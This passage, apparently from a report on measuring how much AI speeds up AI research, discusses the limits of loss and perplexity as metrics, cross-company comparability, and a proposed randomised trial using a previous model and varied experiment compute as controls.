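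Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published the company's own loss curve. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool because it helps predict how strong a model will be after the main phase of training. But loss is flawed as the basis for a limit because it misses everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index. If that index has roughly the same scale as Epoch AI's, on which doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points, the gap corresponds to an elevenfold increase in compute.

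A measure of acceleration based only on the loss curve would have a serious fault, because it would miss gains from work done after the main phase of training. For example, a company's index might normally rise by 10 points a year, half from the main phase and half from later work. If AI makes the later work three times as productive, the index rises by 20 points a year, twice the previous pace, but the loss curve looks the same as before.

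Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, measured the size of this blind spot for reasoning models with downloadable weights. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on Epoch AI's index rose 52% as fast as at the frontier of such models, with an interval from 35% to 75%. Tracking perplexity alone would therefore miss about half of the progress. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models, and it could change if companies responded to a limit by putting more effort into reinforcement learning. Kaplan expects companies to respond that way and warns that it might be the more dangerous path.

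Evaluators also can't use perplexity to compare companies directly, because each company tests its models on its own code. A score of 0.8 at OpenAI doesn't mean the same as 0.8 at Anthropic. A shared set of hidden code, held by an outside evaluator, would solve this until some of it leaked into training data. But within one company, perplexity is a useful check on the index. If both speed up, the main phase of training has probably improved. If only the index does, the cause could be reinforcement learning, extra computing at the time of use, or tuning to the benchmarks, and an evaluator would need new tasks to find out which.

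### The previous model as a control

Researchers can't run a neutral shadow of Anthropic, a copy of the company with the same staff and chips but no useful AI. Anthropic's past is a poor substitute because too much else has changed, and so are its competitors because they use AI too. The best available control is the previous model, which Cunningham and colleagues proposed using in a randomised trial.

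METR tried this on a small scale in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants received either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and had eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning program run faster. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the Opus group reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8. Nobody had to work without AI, which avoided the problem that weakened the developer trial. But the pilot covered only one task with a clear goal, and reducing people's active work doesn't equally shorten a research project in which they spend days waiting for chips.

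Inside a company, the trial should vary experiment compute as well as the model. Teams could work for several months on similar problems in four groups:

| | Usual experiment compute | Double experiment compute |
|---|---|---|
| Previous model | 1.00 | 1.37 |
| Newer model | 1.38 | 1.89 |

The numbers show the teams' relative progress as predicted by Greenblatt's formula, assuming the newer model gives a labour uplift of 1.8. If extra compute helped much less than predicted, more of the acceleration would be due to AI, as Cotra assumes. If it helped as much as predicted, the company could combine the result with its records of past compute to test Tadepalli's division of the credit. An outside evaluator should score the teams' results on hidden tests without knowing which model each team used.

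It would still be hard to keep the groups in such a trial from influencing each other. A team with the older model can read the code of colleagues who have the newer one and adopt their discoveries, which makes the newer model look less useful than it is. The company could delay sharing between groups or assign whole departments to one model, but it would then have fewer independent units to compare. It would also have to keep some researchers on a worse model for months, which a company racing its competitors is unlikely to do unless a regulator or its own safety policy requires it.
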